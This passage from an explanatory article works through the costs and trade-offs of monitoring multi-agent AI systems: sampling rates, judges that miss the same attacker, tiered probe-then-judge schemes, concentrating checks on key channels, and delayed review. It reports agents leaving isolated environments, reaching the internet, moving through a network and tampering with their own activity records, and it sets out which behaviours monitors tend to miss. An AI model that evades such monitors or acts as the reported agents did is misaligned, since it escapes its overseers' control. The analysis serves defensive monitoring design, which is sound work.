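$$\frac{60}{1.5 + q\,(1.5 + f v)}$$

tasks a minute, as long as nearly all messages are honest. The table uses a false positive rate of 5%.

| Share checked | No false alarms | A second model clears each in 15 seconds | A person clears each in 5 minutes |
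|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33 | 31 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 27 | 23 | 6.2 |
| 100% | 20 | 16 | 3.3 |

When a person reviews the alarms, false alarms take ten times as much time as the checks themselves, an average of 15 seconds per checked message compared with 1.5. If every message were checked, eight people would be busy clearing honest agents at any given moment. Lowering the false positive rate therefore helps an operator who uses human review more than a faster judge does.

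### When the judge keeps missing the same attacker

The sampling formula treats every check as a new chance to catch the culprit. That is too optimistic if the judge has blind spots. At the other extreme, suppose it always recognizes the bad messages of 70% of attackers and never recognizes those of the other 30%. Its recall per message is still 0.7, but the chance of catching an attacker is now

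$$0.7\,\big(1-(1-q)^5\big)$$

This gives 47% for a 20% sample, 68% for a 50% sample and 70% for checking everything. Checking all the messages instead of half would reduce the remaining throughput by a quarter and raise the figure by two percentage points.

Real judges probably lie between these extremes, but there is good reason to expect some repeated misses. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that current monitoring is particularly likely to miss slow and persistent attempts, coordination visible only across the group, changes to an agent's own logs, and the use of a permitted tool for an unintended purpose. A judge that reads messages one at a time would miss coordination among agents however many messages it read. An operator whose judge repeatedly misses one kind of behaviour should spend the money on a different kind of detector.

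### How much checking is worth it

The right amount of checking depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. Suppose the chain runs all day, one attack of five messages happens each day, and catching any of the five prevents the harm. The operator can measure the harm as the number of finished tasks worth giving up to prevent one attack. Each increase in checking reduces output by 9,600 tasks a day, and the table shows how large the harm must be to justify it.

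| Increase in the share checked | Harm needed, independent misses | Harm needed, repeated misses |
|---|---|---|
| From 0% to 20% | 18,000 tasks | 20,000 tasks |
| From 20% to 50% | 27,000 tasks | 46,000 tasks |
| From 50% to 100% | 85,000 tasks | 440,000 tasks |

If attacks happen once in a hundred days, all these figures are a hundred times larger. The operator can also buy more machines instead of completing fewer tasks, and the price of the machines then replaces the value of the lost work in the calculation.

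When a single message does all the harm, the operator should instead check every message or none. The chance of catching that message grows in proportion to q, while each additional check reduces throughput slightly less than the one before. Checking every message is worthwhile only if the harm is equivalent to losing more than about 41,000 tasks. Random sampling is therefore better suited to harm that builds up over many messages, such as slow sabotage of a codebase, than to a single leaked password.

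### Does more detection mean less throughput?

For a judge that shares the agents' machines, it does. As a general rule, the claim fails in several ways.

A more accurate detector can also take less time. In its tests, AcMAS caught 92% to 95% of malicious cases and took 0.22% of the reply time, whereas the judge in the example catches 70% and doubles the time. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes similar probes for catching agents that cheat on their tasks, which the company says are efficient enough for real-time use at scale. These checks need little extra computation if the operator has access to the activations, because the agent's model has already computed them, but false alarms can still lower throughput. A change of work led AcMAS to flag every honest agent. It would then have corrected every reply, lowering the chain's throughput to about 35.5 tasks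 a minute if each correction took the reported time, or about 20 if each took as long as a full reply.

Some checks that take little compute don't use AI. According to Inc. Russia, the technology blogger Simon Willison prefers detailed logs of network activity and conventional analysis tools to AI monitors, and thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic watched their networks too loosely. Such logs can show that an agent contacted a forbidden server, but not that Coder 3's generator is weak.

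Removing communication links can also save more tokens than a monitor uses. In a fully connected team of ten, every agent reads nine messages per round, or 18,000 tokens in total at 200 tokens per message. If each agent reads only three colleagues' messages, the total falls to 6,000. Adding a judge that reads all ten messages brings it to 8,000, still less than half the original. The team with fewer links may be safer even without the judge, since attacks in Zhang and colleagues' tests succeeded less than half as often with 30% of the links as with all of them. The saving in time is proportionally smaller than the saving in tokens, because models read much faster than they write. Removing links may also cut the one through which an honest agent would have raised an objection.

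Detection can even raise throughput when the attack itself consists of delay. An agent that prolongs the work can add 68% to a team's token use, as it did in Xie and colleagues' decentralized teams. Suppose tokens limit throughput, a share a of tasks suffers such an attack, and a monitor with recall r adds a share m to the cost of every task but removes the delay whenever it catches the culprit. The monitor pays for itself if

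$$0.68\,a\,r > m$$

A monitor with 20% overhead and perfect recall would save time overall only if attacks affected more than 29% of tasks. With the 56% recall that AgentXposed achieved against delay attacks, that threshold rises to 53%. Few operators face attacks that often, so speed alone will rarely justify a monitor with such high overhead. With AcMAS's overhead of 0.22%, a monitor with perfect recall would save time once attacks affected 0.3% of tasks, but AcMAS hasn't been shown to detect delay.

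Counting only correct results also changes the comparison. A chain that finishes 40 tasks a minute but gets a fifth of them wrong delivers 32 correct results, slightly fewer than a monitored chain that finishes 33 and gets them all right. At these speeds, monitoring increases the number of correct results if it prevents errors in more than about one task in six.

Finally, an incident can stop work altogether. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement-learning training (training by trial and error) on its newest models for two weeks, after the Hugging Face breach and unexpectedly strong results from an unreleased model. A monitor that reduces throughput by 17% loses as much work in 12 weeks as a two-week stop. This favours monitoring only if the monitor would have prevented the stop, and OpenAI's pause had more than one cause.

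### Cheap checks first, expensive checks later

A tiered system runs a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap check flags. Suppose a probe reads every message in 3 milliseconds, catches 95% of bad messages and flags 10% of honest ones. The 1.5-second judge from the example then reads only the flagged messages. If the errors of the two are independent, the results are as follows:

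| Scheme | Recall per message | False positive rate | Catches at least one of five | Tasks per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads everything | 70% | 5% | 99.8% | 20 |
| Judge reads a random 10% | 7% | 0.5% | 30% | 36 |
| Probe first, then judge | 66.5% | 0.5% | 99.6% | 36 |

The tiered system detects nearly as much as a judge that reads everything, with the overhead of judging a 10% sample. Its recall must be between 65% and 70%, however much the probe's misses overlap with the judge's. Its false positive rate is less certain, and could be as high as 5% if the judge wrongly flags the same honest messages as the probe.

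Several companies already build monitors this way. Apollo Research, which studies unauthorized behaviour by AI models, launched a tool called Watcher in February. According to Inc. Russia, it checks a coding agent's next action before it runs, looking for risks such as leaking data or deleting files without permission. A fast general filter passes suspicious actions to a more specialized check, which can ask a person for confirmation or block the action. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind that use activation probes first and a language model for the suspicious cases. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind systems target people who misuse a model, not agents with a hidden aim.

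In OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company describes four layers followed by a human response:

1. Activation probes look for worrying patterns at low cost. OpenAI accepts some false alarms here in order to miss less.
2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
3. An investigative agent reconstructs what happened, and can read the agent's full history and run code in an isolated environment.
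4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking* reports that OpenAI also sends its reviewer model a random 5% of the activity that its probes did not flag. In the example above, this would lower throughput from 36 to 35 tasks a minute and barely improve recall, but it would reveal what the probe misses. Without the sample, messages in the probe's blind spots would never reach the judge, so the operator would never learn of those blind spots. If the judge recognizes 70% of bad messages, each one it finds in the sample represents about 29 that got past the probe.

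OpenAI skips the probes for its most advanced reinforcement-learning runs and for the internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent. It sends both straight to the reviewer model, which checks them at the end of each turn. The company evidently thinks reviewing every turn is worth the resources where it expects the most trouble.

If staff wrongly dismiss one in five true alarms, the tiered system's recall falls from 66.5% to 53%. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a similar case. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop, and the breach followed in July. More detection at the first layer would not have helped, because the tool had already raised the alarm.

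### Guarding the most important channels

Random sampling treats all messages alike, although some can do far more damage than others. In the software team, all code passes through the three links from the reviewers to the tester. Checking only those links takes 3 checks instead of 14 and still covers every piece of code before the tester runs it. A judge on those links would see Coder 3's generator even if Reviewer 2 were colluding with Coder 3.

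An operator can't simply ignore the other links, because an attacker who knew this would use them. Suppose a bad message does 10 units of damage on each of the three links to the tester and 4 units on each of the other 11, and the operator can afford to check 20% of messages. If the judge's recall is 0.7 and it checks a share q of the messages on a link, a bad message that would do damage d there does an expected

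$$d\,(1-0.7q)$$

If the operator spreads the checks evenly, the attacker can expect to do 8.6 units of damage by choosing the best link. The operator does best by checking 86% of the messages to the tester and 2% of the rest, which makes all the links equally attractive to the attacker. With the same number of checks, this lowers the expected damage to 3.9 units on any link. The damage figures are invented, and an operator would have to estimate them, but the gain from concentrating the checks is large enough to hold even if the estimates are rough.

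The planner's messages are also worth monitoring because, as Pramod and colleagues point out, someone can split a harmful goal among several agents so that none of them receives a suspicious request. A monitor that watches each worker separately can miss the goal, just as one that reads single messages can. They suggest watching the orchestrator, whose record contains every part of the request. This takes much less work than rereading all the workers' conversations, but it would not expose a worker like Coder 3 that departs from an innocent request on its own.

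Guarding channels works only if the harm travels through them. Yang and colleagues stress that claims about a defence can cover only the interactions it can observe. The operator therefore has to treat access to shared files as a channel too.

### Reviewing the work afterwards

Reviewing outputs later doesn't slow the chain, and the operator can do it when machines are idle, but a bad output can cause harm before the review catches it. At 40 tasks a minute, the chain finishes 600 tasks in 15 minutes, 1,200 in half an hour and 57,600 in a day, and any of them may have used the bad output.

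OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart for its most advanced training runs and internal Codex traffic. In September, a model in training found a way onto the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident, during which these monitors had not been running. They raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents had left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before Hugging Face's systems were breached. A half-hour delay would therefore have been short enough in that case. But OpenAI had expanded the monitors in response to that incident, so the replay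 is weak evidence of how quickly they would catch an unfamiliar one.

Reviewing old records on a large scale is slow and expensive. OpenAI says it is searching 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records for unintended activity by its agents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The Indian Express and Kitson (2026), in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, both report these figures. At that rate, the review costs at least $15 million a month, and OpenAI plans to devote more computing power to it. This cost isn't comparable with the 20% overhead for monitoring work in progress, because it covers an investigation of past incidents across the company's systems.

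The review also shows that harm can go unnoticed for months. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI's agents accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public data on bushfires in June. OpenAI discovered this about three months later, on September 29, and informed the state government after another 48 hours of review.

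Later review also depends on storing activity records where the agents can't change them. Arora told The Indian Express that roughly one in five of the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident had tried to tamper with their own records.

One compromise is to let agents exchange drafts without waiting and hold only irreversible actions for a check. Yang and colleagues note that a preventive defence has to act before harm becomes irreversible, which in the software team means before the code goes live or an email reaches a customer. One inline check at that point adds 1.5 seconds to a task in the ten-stage chain, compared with 15 seconds for a check at every stage. However, the team's internal work remains exposed, and if the final check rejects the weak generator, every task that relied on it must start again.
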